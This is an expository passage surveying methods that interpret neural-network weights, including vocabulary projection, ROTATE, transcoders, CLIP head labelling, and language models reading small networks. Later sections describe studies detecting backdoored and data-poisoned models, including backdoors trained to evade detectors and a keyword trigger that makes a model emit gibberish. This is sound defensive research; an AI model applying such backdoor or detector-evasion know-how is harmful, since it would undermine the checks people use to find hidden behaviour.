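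An experiment with a known answer gives better support. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the smaller GPT-2 base to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, then projected the change in the weights onto the vocabulary. The resulting word lists often contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", so someone who didn't know the purpose of the fine-tuning could have guessed it.

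This worked for weights that read from the stream, but not for those that write to it, and Dar and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that the retrained model passed its final stream to a new two-class classifier instead of W_U, so training didn't push its output weights toward the vectors of particular words. If so, projecting output weights through W_U is informative only when the model itself applies W_U to the final stream.

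### Testing the projection

In one part of the paper, Dar and colleagues did run the model. They gave GPT-2 medium 60 film reviews and recorded the stream after each layer, along with the most active neurons and parts of attention heads. They checked how many of the stream's top 100 tokens also appeared in the top 100 lists of the active weights. The overlap was larger than with a stream vector taken at random from elsewhere in the data.

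This evidence is weaker than it may seem. A layer adds its active output weights to the stream, so the projection of the stream automatically includes their projections. Similarly, neurons are most active when their input weights have a large dot product with the stream. Even a random matrix in place of E would probably produce some extra overlap. Shuffling the token names would not change the result.

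Dar and colleagues made a more informative comparison between two copies of BERT, trained separately from different random starting weights. They projected each copy's weights through its own embedding matrix. They then calculated the correlation between every weight vector in one copy and every one in the other, averaged the absolute values for each pair of layers, and matched the layers to maximize the total. Layers tended to match the same-numbered layer in the other copy. When they compared the weights without projecting them, the matches looked random.

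The rotation argument explains this. If copy B were copy A with only its stream rotated, their weight vectors might look completely different, but their projections would be identical. Real copies differ by more than a rotation, but they share a vocabulary, so a given number stands for the same token in both. The projection replaces coordinates that differ between the copies with a list in vocabulary order, and the match depends on that shared order.

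The comparison requires knowing which row in one model corresponds to which row in the other, but not what token any row represents. If we shuffled the vocabularies of both copies in the same way, every correlation would stay the same, but if we shuffled only one, we would expect the match to disappear. The result therefore shows that inner weights have a consistent relation to particular tokens across separately trained models, which a random matrix could not produce.

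The last test uses the vocabulary to connect two models. Dar and colleagues took stream vectors from GPT-2 medium and converted them into the coordinates of GPT-2 base with the matrix

E_A E_B⁺

where E_A and E_B are the two models' embedding matrices and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. (Nobody has to read a list here, so a true inverse is the better choice.) They passed the result to the three layers of GPT-2 base that they had trained on film reviews. There was no further training to fit the two models together.

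When the combined model took its vectors from the top layers of GPT-2 medium, it judged about 70% of reviews correctly in 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds. The other eight runs did no better than guessing (50%). The successes are hard to explain unless the two models use their vocabularies in related ways in their inner layers. But the eight failures show that a shared vocabulary is not enough to translate reliably between models.

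### Singular vectors

A neuron is not necessarily the best unit to read. Another approach applies the singular value decomposition to a whole weight matrix W, which rewrites its effect on a vector x as

xW = σ₁(x · a₁)b₁ + σ₂(x · a₂)b₂ + …

The vectors a are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors b, and each number σ measures how strongly its pair contributes. If W writes to the stream, one can multiply each b by W_U and read the top tokens.

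Researchers who tried this on GPT-2 medium judged about 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest vectors in its later layers to be clearly interpretable. One attention head in layer 22 has separate vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head has a vector with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Random matrices gave no such groups, so the groups don't come from W_U alone. Deleting a vector also changed the scores of its own tokens more than those of unrelated tokens.

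One of the researchers remarked that interpreting the vectors usually requires some data to compare them with. Here the vocabulary replaces that data. The decomposition requires neither data nor the vocabulary, but without W_U its vectors would be lists of arbitrary coordinates.

There are two reasons not to treat each vector as a unit that the model uses. First, when two singular values σ are equal, the decomposition doesn't determine the individual vectors. The table for a head that copies "cat" and "dog" equally strongly has singular values 3 and 3, so a decomposition that mixes the two words is equally valid. Nearly equal values make the vectors unstable for the same reason. Second, readable groups of words may reflect which words occur together in the training text, rather than a distinct operation in the model. An old technique in information retrieval also produces such groups, by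 applying the same decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document.

### Splitting a neuron into directions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the list for a single neuron can mix several topics or look like noise. ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy and colleagues, looks for directions close to the neuron's weights that each give a clearer list.

To measure how clear a list is, it uses kurtosis. Let z be the scores that a direction gives to the tokens, with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

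kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives great weight to scores far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 have a score of 1 and all the others 0, the kurtosis is about 95.

Avrahamy and colleagues found evidence that kurtosis is related to meaning. Earlier research had identified neurons that each promote a single concept. The typical such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. They also tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2-7B. It started close to zero and rose sharply early on, mostly in the middle and final layers.

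Starting from a neuron's weights w, the algorithm searches for a vector v of the same length that minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vW_U) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards lists in which a few tokens stand out. The second penalizes directions that differ from the neuron's own, and λ balances the two terms. Without the second term, the search could find a direction that has a very clear list but is unrelated to the neuron.

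Repeating the search from different starting points mostly finds the same direction, so after each round the algorithm masks the tokens whose scores stand out most before searching again. Avrahamy and colleagues run 50 rounds per weight vector. In a test with 20 rounds, the directions accounted for an average of 78% of the length of the neuron's weight vector with masking and 19% without it. Four runs on the same 50 neurons found closely matching directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

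The directions explain why neuron 9005 in layer 18 of the language model Gemma-2-2B activates positively on computer code with comparisons and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Like many recent models, Gemma uses neurons with two sets of input weights, a gate and a second set that determines the sign, and multiplies their results. One direction in the gate corresponds to "negative" and another to "until". The second set also has a direction for "until", but its dot product with the "until" phrases is negative, which makes the activation negative. This reverses the neuron's output, which then promotes words such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

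Plain projection would miss most of the words ROTATE finds. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the top 50 tokens for each direction were outside the neuron's own top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, but randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle, so the lists can't be trusted without checking how the neuron behaves.

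### Checking the directions against behavior

For their main check, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each direction. A language model then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. They counted a direction as faithful if the neuron activated significantly more strongly on the sentences that fit. They ran the same check on sparse autoencoder features, choosing those most similar to the neuron's weights.

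| | Share of faithful directions |
|---|---|
| ROTATE, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 |
| ROTATE, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 |
| ROTATE, Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 |
| ROTATE, Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 |
| Sparse autoencoders, same four layers | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Random baseline | 0.17 to 0.25 |

ROTATE did better than the autoencoders in every layer, although in Gemma more than half of its directions failed the test. The comparison somewhat favors ROTATE, because the autoencoders were trained to describe the whole stream, while ROTATE starts from the particular neuron being explained.

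Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a version of plain projection that treats a neuron's top 50 tokens as its first "direction", the next 50 as its second, and so on. Only 10% of these directions were faithful. Most of them come from much further down the list, so this result doesn't show that the ordinary top 50 tokens are useless.

In another test, an AI judge had to pick which of five descriptions matched a passage that activated a neuron. It was right 49% to 60% of the time with ROTATE and 36% to 49% with the autoencoders, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing a direction from a neuron's input weights also brought the neuron's activation close to zero on passages that matched the direction, and had little effect on other passages.

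ROTATE's descriptions were also combined into one account of the whole neuron. Descriptions based on activations usually come from the passages that activate a neuron most. On passages with more moderate activation, ranked 100th to 500th, a judge preferred ROTATE's combined description to a leading activation-based one 63% to 69% of the time. On the strongest passages, ROTATE nearly tied with a baseline that combined activating passages with plain projection. This fits the idea that weights reflect more of what a neuron does than its most extreme examples do, though ROTATE's descriptions also draw partly on activating passages.

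### What ROTATE takes from outside the weights

The search for directions uses only weights and hardly depends on what the tokens are. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so shuffling the tokens' names would lead to the same directions. But the search does need W_U, because it looks for directions in which a few individual tokens stand out. Replacing the tokens with an equal number of random mixtures of tokens would usually bring the scores much closer to a normal distribution, leaving little for the search to find.

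The one exception is "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. The search kept finding these instead of meaningful words, so Avrahamy and colleagues excluded a list of known ones from the start. A token's rarity in training is a fact about the data, although an analyst can detect some rare tokens from their unusual weights.

Other steps need more:

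| Step | Runs the model | Text used | Needs token names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for directions | No | None | No, only the positions of glitch tokens |
| Describing them | Yes | Best-matching passages from 2 million tokens | Yes |
| Testing whether they are faithful | Yes | Sentences written by a language model | Yes |
| Matching passages to descriptions | Yes | Passages from the same 2 million tokens | Yes |

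Avrahamy and colleagues also chose layers where they expected the vocabulary to fit. Gemma uses one matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so they tested an early layer and a later one. Llama has separate matrices, so they used layers 18 and 22, where earlier research had found the stream to be closest to W_U. The share of faithful directions in Llama fell to about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, while in Gemma it stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 from layer 2 to layer 24. All of these results were above the random baseline, so the choice of layers improved Llama's results but does not fully account for them. An analyst might also be able to choose similar layers from the weights alone, since kurtosis tends to be highest in the middle and later layers.

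ROTATE also loses some of the compute savings that make weight-only methods attractive. It takes about 3.8 hours on a powerful graphics processor to process all 9,216 neurons in one layer of Gemma, whereas plain projection needs only one matrix multiplication. However, its running time doesn't depend on the size of any dataset.

The method searches for directions in which a few words stand out, so it can't describe what components do when they use directions of the stream that have little to do with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues point to research on such components, which regulate how confident a model is or keep track of position.

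## Dictionaries, text encoders and trained readers in place of the vocabulary

Many units in the middle of a language model respond to combinations of words or to the results of earlier layers, so no short list of tokens describes them. Image networks have no tokens. To interpret weights like these, researchers have used features learned from recorded activations, phrases that a text encoder converts into vectors, components found by deleting parts of the weights, and language models that take the weights directly as input. All of these methods need a source of names for what they find, and most also need data.

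### Transcoders and fixed connections

In a transcoder, the wide, sparsely active replacement for an MLP, the units are called features, and they work like neurons. A feature with activation a adds a times its output weights d to the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer multiplies the stream by its own input weights e. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore write the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one, at one position in the text, as

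a (d · e)

The activation a depends on the input, but d · e, a virtual weight, is fixed. If d · e is 0.8, an activation of 2.5 contributes 2. The same split works for ordinary neurons, but a transcoder feature usually responds to fewer unrelated things, so its connections are easier to describe.

The fixed part covers only the direct path. If an attention head brings the information from another position, the contribution also depends on how much attention that position gets. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a more reliable formula that includes indirect paths within the model. But it holds attention and normalization at their values for one input, so the second factor is no longer the same for every input.

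To see how much an analyst can learn from these connections, Dunefsky and colleagues ran eight or nine blind case studies (the paper gives both numbers). They picked random features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. Someone who has already seen such text may notice only the connections that fit it.

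The rules still allowed an analyst to recover much of a hidden prompt. First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so an analyst who knows which of them are active can multiply their input weights by W_E and look up the top tokens. In six of the studies, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also banned information about which first-layer features were active. The analyst could follow fixed connections back to the first layer and look up the tokens there, so the names came from the vocabulary even in these six studies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write that the case studies showed that transcoders can help explain what a feature does, but that the work was mainly manual.

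### WeightLens step by step

WeightLens, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, automates this kind of reading. It works through the layers from first to last, and for each feature it does the following:

1. It multiplies the feature's input weights by W_E and its output weights by W_U, and keeps the tokens whose scores are far above average. The threshold is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
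2. It calculates the fixed connections from all features in earlier layers and keeps those more than 3 standard deviations out. The feature inherits the token lists of these earlier features.
3. It runs each candidate input token through the model by itself and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

The description consists of the tokens that pass the third step. The analyst can add the tokens that the feature promotes, but this test can't confirm them.

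The third step is needed because the first two let a lot of noise through. If connections were random numbers from a normal distribution, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer of Gemma's transcoders would pass the threshold in step 2.

Interpreting a feature in layer 20 of Gemma that responds to forms of the word "all" requires both of the later steps. The tokens with the highest scores in step 1, vocabulary projection, are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates the feature. But the feature has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". When Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on "The team completed all", this connection made one of the two largest contributions to the layer 20 feature.

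The test in step 3 can also leave open whether a connection matters. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens keeps the token "receptor", which activates this feature. The feature also has a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", which seems to fit plotting code, but neither word activates it in isolation. Finding out whether the connection matters inside real code would require running the model on real code.

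WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. In Gemma and Llama, the share with validated descriptions is highest in the early layers and drops in the middle layers, where an alternative to the vocabulary would help most.

Where WeightLens works, its descriptions are about as good as those based on activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the two for about 250 features per layer, using a language model as the judge. WeightLens generally did better when the test was whether new text written to fit the description activates the feature. Activation-based descriptions did better when the test was whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit, which suggests that WeightLens misses some of what features respond to.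 When WeightLens found no description, activation-based ones were usually poor too, so some of these features may be hard to describe by any method.

The forward passes in step 3 need no dataset, because the vocabulary is a complete list of single tokens. But the text used to train the transcoders still limits what WeightLens can find. Nothing in training pushes a transcoder to learn a feature for something that never appears in that text. WeightLens also analyzes mostly the transcoder's weights rather than the model's, and the transcoder may behave differently from the model on inputs unlike the training text.

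### Naming parts of CLIP with phrases

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Since the text encoder can turn any phrase into a vector, it can do for an image network what W_U does for a language model. Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH, uses the text encoder to name parts of the image encoder's attention heads.

For each head, SITH multiplies W_V by W_O and takes the singular value decomposition of the product. This gives 64 directions that the head can write to the stream, or 4,096 for the 64 heads in the last four layers. The image encoder's final matrix converts each direction into the space that images and text share. SITH then compares the converted direction with the vectors of 1.35 million phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge.

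The nearest phrase is often incomplete. If the list has no phrase for "a red apple", a direction with that meaning may come out as just "apple" or just "red". SITH therefore approximates each direction as a weighted sum of several phrases and adds them one at a time. Let r be the part of the direction that the sum doesn't yet explain, and g the vector of a candidate phrase. The next phrase is the one with the highest value of

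r · g + λ × (average of g · gⱼ over the phrases already chosen)

The first term favors phrases that explain what is left, and the second favors phrases related to the earlier ones. If λ is 0.3, a phrase with a first term of 0.20 and an average similarity of 0.6 scores 0.38, so it beats one with a first term of 0.25 and an average similarity of 0.1, which scores 0.28. The phrases chosen for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Those for other directions were about winter, the Californian coast and pairs of things.

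The labels are accurate enough to guide changes to the model. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. Gentile and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how closely each direction's phrases were related to backgrounds or locations, then removed every direction rated 3 or higher.

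| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions removed, chosen with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Since removing random directions made the model slightly worse, the gain must come from choosing the right ones. Other edits helped less. When Gentile and colleagues removed directions related to unsafe content, unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe image 29.5% of the time, up only from 29.3%.

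They also checked the labels against pictures. For each direction, they searched CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, for the pictures whose vectors were most similar to it. An AI judge then rated how well the pictures matched the phrases, and the ratings were high in all four layers, especially the last.

### The average image in a data-free method

Gentile and colleagues call SITH fully data-free, but it does use a dataset to correct for a known quirk of CLIP. Image vectors and text vectors form two separate clusters, even when they have the same meaning, and this makes them hard to compare. As the paper's supplement explains, SITH subtracts an average from each side:

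direction − average image vector

phrase − average phrase vector

SITH also rescales the results to length 1. The average phrase vector comes from the ConceptNet list, but the average image vector comes from CC12M, a dataset of pictures, so someone had to run the image encoder on those pictures before SITH could name anything.

The correction is the same vector for all 4,096 directions and doesn't involve any captions, but it can still change which name a direction gets. For example, if a direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the corrected vectors for the phrases "sea" and "tree" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the uncorrected direction is nearer to "sea". Subtracting an average image vector of (0.5, 0) changes the direction to (0.3, 0.6), which is nearer to "tree". An average over medical scans instead of web pictures would shift the directions by a different vector and could change some of the names.

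SITH depends much more on the text encoder, which learned from captioned pictures to match words with images. Scrambling the text encoder's tokenizer would leave the decomposition of the heads unchanged, but phrases would get the wrong vectors and SITH would output the wrong names.

SITH's results also depend on the list of phrases. Two lists from earlier research leave out unsafe phrases, so SITH couldn't correctly label a direction for violence with either one. One of these lists also drops phrases that are too similar to others, which removes distinctions such as the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". Of the four lists that Gentile and colleagues tried, ConceptNet gave the closest approximations.

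### Splitting weights by deleting them

The singular value decomposition uses only the weights, but it may not find the parts that a model uses. Parameter decomposition uses data to look for them. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) express each weight matrix as a sum of many simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For every training input, small extra networks estimate how much each part matters. The method deletes random amounts of the parts that seem unimportant, runs the model, and adjusts the parts and the estimates to keep the output nearly unchanged while counting as few parts as possible as important for any one input.

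The earlier head that copies "cat" and "dog" equally strongly shows what the data adds. It turns (1, 0), for "cat", into (3, 0), and (0, 1), for "dog", into (0, 3). One could split it into a part that copies "cat" and a part that copies "dog", or into a part that acts on the sum of the two words and a part that acts on their difference. The singular value decomposition allows both splits. If each input contains only one of the words, the first split needs one part per input, while the second needs two, which contribute (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) for "cat". Parameter decomposition would therefore produce the first split. If the training inputs always contained both words in equal amounts, it would produce the second.

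So the decomposition here depends on the choice of inputs as well as the weights, which is why Gentile and colleagues call this kind of decomposition data-dependent, in contrast to their own. This also matters for backdoors. The parts have to add up to the original weights, so they would still include the weights behind a backdoor. But if no training input contains the trigger, nothing in the training would separate those weights into a part of their own.

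Parameter decomposition yields unnamed parts. To name one, an analyst would have to look at the inputs for which it matters or project it onto the vocabulary.

### Training a language model to read weights

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions about the weights of other networks. These networks are one-layer toy transformers that classify four-token sequences into ten classes. A learned matrix converts each row of weights into a vector that Qwen can take as input, and a tag shows which of the network's matrices the row belongs to.

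Kabra and colleagues first tried to train the reader to calculate a network's output from its weights. When it had to compute a whole MLP in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. A method that ignored the MLP's weights and used only its input vector could reach 45.1%. The reader succeeded only after they gave it one multiplication at a time and left the other steps to ordinary code. It then got 99% of outputs right on networks it had not seen.

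For the safety test, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader on about 4,400 networks, many with faults they had added on purpose. They set neurons' weights to zero in some networks, enlarged the attention weights or added noise in others, and in still others trained one token to push the network's answer toward a certain class. The reader learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether the network has dead neurons or how strong the main path through attention is. They knew the correct answers because they had made the networks.

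None of these networks had a backdoor. The researchers then tested the reader on 50 networks with backdoors and 50 without, and turned its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.93 when the trigger was a token in the first position. On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor it was 0.81:

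| Backdoor | Trained reader | Hand-made attention test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Same, but trained to evade detectors | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| First position, but 50 times weaker | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The hand-made test, which measures the attention weights that copy information, is slightly better on the standard backdoor but no better than guessing on the last two. The trained reader does reasonably well on all four.

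The reader works without information about what any token stands for. Kabra and colleagues withheld the embeddings, and each network had its own random assignment of tokens to classes, so there were no word meanings to learn. But training the reader required a collection of networks with labels, from which it learned to connect patterns in the weights with words such as "strong" and "dead".

As a result, the reader can flag a network but can't identify the trigger. It probably also relies on fairly simple statistics. A version that started from the reader trained to calculate outputs did worse on the mixture, at 0.73. Kabra and colleagues explain that the questions are about properties such as the size of weights, and being able to multiply weights helps little with those. They say the reader detects signs that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoors themselves.

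False alarms would also be a problem. To catch 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader has to flag 20% of clean networks. If 10 networks out of 1,000 had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones.

### Game networks with labeled inputs

In November 2026, researchers found that some general-purpose language models could read small networks without special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and asked which game the network played. Astra, which had no tools, correctly answered Breakout with 99% confidence.

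The prompt explained the inputs. The board has 10 × 10 cells, and for each cell the network receives five numbers, which stand for the player's piece, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of these 500 inputs has a weight to each of the 32 units in the first layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known cell and a known kind of object.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a person could use this to name most of the games. For each input, one calculates the overall size of its 32 weights,

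√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and colors the cell accordingly. In the map for the player's piece, Breakout's paddle shows up as a row along the bottom, and in Pac-Man one can see the maze.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when the weights in each matrix were shuffled. The researchers explain that the maps look like the games because, if nothing ever appears in a cell during training, its weights receive no updates and keep their small starting values. Each map is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared, so the models were reading input statistics from the weights with the help of input labels.

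To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three runs. Given an earlier network that had learned to use only six of the holes, Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt.

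But Astra mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movements well but never identified the ship as the shooter, and it called the game Frogger every time. In the third game, the player stays in the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked out that these actions shoot in one of three runs, after inferring that they must do something other than move the player.

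### When a reader can do without the labels

Goworek and colleagues also report a contrary result. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to write the weights of a Breakout network without training, and it succeeded both then and in the repeat experiment. Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate such a network into a Python program using its weights, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

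The two models did this even when nobody told them anything about the game. They worked out from the weights that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, and Claude also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. A reader who already knows Breakout can guess what the inputs represent from the network's structure, much as the programmer in Olah's example can recognize a variable as "seconds" from how the program uses it.

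However, this network was unusually easy to read. Astra wrote the Breakout network for Takehi and colleagues, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Its units mostly act as on/off switches. A network trained in the normal way uses nearly all its weights. On the trained networks for the new games, Astra missed most of the rules even though it had the labels.

### Class names from memory

Small image classifiers are a better test of where a reader gets its words, because the numbers in the output layer have no obvious names. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the plain-text weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters. Claude had no tools and no special training in reading weights. Ahmed told Claude in the prompt that the inputs were color images but didn't name the dataset or the classes.

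Claude recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, by noticing that the output layer treats outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differently from the other six. These four are the vehicles in the usual class order.

Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes the order of the outputs but not what the network has learned. Claude found the group of four in its new place but named the classes as if they were still in the usual order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it identified the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. This repeats the tokenizer example, in which "cat" and "dog" were swapped, on a real network. There was only one such run, but in a separate session Claude wrote that the weights show "which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

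Claude also got the names wrong when the dataset was less famous. One network sorted satellite pictures into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude took it for a classifier of animal photos. Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green favors output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when the real class was trees. It also mistook networks that classify handwritten Japanese characters for handwritten digit classifiers, and networks that classify pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks.

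Ahmed concludes that Claude got the structure from the weights and the class names largely from its memory of public datasets. A reader like this doesn't need a labeled collection of networks, because it has already learned from its training text how such datasets usually look. Claude always took Kundu's small language models to be trained on English, which fits the same explanation.

This evidence is limited because Ahmed tested one model, mostly once per condition, and nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. Claude also inferred some things from the weights that it could not have known from memory alone. For example, the prompt described the inputs as color images, but Claude inferred that the character networks were trained on grayscale images because the weights for red, green and blue had stayed so close together. That inference relied on knowing how a common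 software library chooses starting weights.

### Looking for a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues also tried the task that matters most for safety, finding hidden behavior in a language model from its weights alone. They trained pairs of models with 190 million parameters, and one model in each pair learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to say which model was poisoned, and it could open the weight files but not run any code.

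When the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. It relied on the embeddings of a few special tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text. These embeddings had clearly changed during the poisoned model's training but still looked random in the clean model. Astra concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but the changes probably came from the gibberish, which consisted of tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, including the special ones.

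Astra had therefore noticed a real difference in how often certain tokens appeared in the two models' training. It could tell this was suspicious because it knew which rows of the table belonged to special tokens and that these rarely appear in normal text. Without the tokenizer, it could still have seen that some rows had changed in only one model, but it would have had less reason to suspect a problem.

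When the poisoned examples came only at the end of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. Astra was also tested on adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. It did better than chance at picking out adapters that made a model lie or run scams (23 of 32), but it could not tell a harmless adapter from one with a backdoor. It chose correctly in 13 of 32 runs at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, and it never found the keyword or worked out what the backdoor does in any of these 64 runs.

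## Why reading token weights still calls for input statistics

An analyst who knows every input label can still misread the simplest connections, the direct ones from each input token to each output token. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the row for IN in the product W_E W_U lists how much that token directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The largest number in the row belongs to "utions", although "utions" never follows IN in the model's training text. From the weights and labels alone, the analyst could therefore wrongly report that the model has learned to write "utions" after IN.

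*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, classes this connection as an interference weight. It is a virtual weight that exists because many features share few dimensions, and it makes the model's predictions slightly worse. (A feature can be a token or anything else that a direction in the network represents.) We can use the tokenizer to name both ends of the connection, but not to tell whether the connection is useful.

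### How a shortage of dimensions creates connections

A network can store five features in a plane by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon, and small trained networks do learn this arrangement. If each vector has length 1, neighboring features have a dot product of 0.31, and features that aren't neighbors have one of −0.81. These dot products are virtual weights between the features. If the network only has to reproduce each feature, all ten weights between different features should be zero, but five directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular.

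Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon. When only A is active, with a value of 1, the outputs for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each and applies ReLU, A's output is 0.69 and the others are 0, so the extra connections do little harm. But when A and C are both active with a value of 1, each lowers the other's output by 0.81, leaving 0.19. B lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, or 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only B has a nonzero output, 0.31, even though the active features were A and C. Whether this error matters depends on how often A and C occur together, and we can't tell that from the five vectors.

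In their toy model of interference weights, Olah and colleagues squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. The network compresses a list x of 100 numbers into 20 and then tries to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is active 2% of the time, so about two are active at once. The virtual weights are the entries of the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW, which would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But its rank is at most 20, so if its diagonal entries are all 1, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal contributes 100, leaving at least 400 for the 9,900 connections between different features, so their typical size is at least about 0.2. Training can influence which pairs of features get the large connections, but it can't remove them all.

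The language model has the same problem. Its direct token-to-token table has 16.8 million entries, all computed from only 2.1 million parameters in W_E and W_U. Training can't set each entry separately, so a step that makes "E" more likely after IN also changes the scores of many other tokens.

### Why size does not expose them

In the 100-feature model, the useful weights connect each feature to itself and are all clearly positive, so an analyst could ignore the small weights and read the rest. But Olah and colleagues point to a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that Anthropic had found in an earlier one-layer language model, where the feature's useful weights and apparent interference weights overlap in size. To reproduce this overlap, they built a second toy model, which compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and has to combine them in a complicated way instead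 of just copying them. Its useful weights vary in size, and some are smaller than some of the interference weights.

Some interference weights may be large because they hardly ever matter. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and never activated features from both sets together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Features from different sets could overlap without hurting the model's performance, so the largest entries in a table may connect things that never occur together.

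Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which features that tend to occur together overlap in a way that strengthens both signals. Suppose the features for "thunder" and "lightning" have a virtual weight of 0.3 between them. If they nearly always appear together, this weight helps the network recover both, but if they never do, the same weight produces a false trace of one whenever the other appears. For this reason, *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures interference in sparse autoencoders using both the features' geometry and how a dataset uses them.

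One could also compare two models trained from different random starts. When Olah and colleagues did this with the 100-feature model, the useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between copies. Comparing direct token-to-token weights would require no text, because the vocabulary shows which entries match, but the second model would have to be trained on text similar to the first model's. Agreement between the models also wouldn't prove that a weight is useful. Olah and colleagues found that in some settings two runs arrive at the same arrangement of features, and the interference would then probably agree too.

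### Measuring a weight's effect on text

Turner, Wu and Batson chose a one-layer model partly because people can already read its tokens and output scores. They needed a transcoder (the sparse replacement for an MLP described earlier) only for the one MLP. The model also has no normalization, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices. Its 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 transcoder features and four attention heads give six kinds of virtual weight:

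| Connection | Number of weights |
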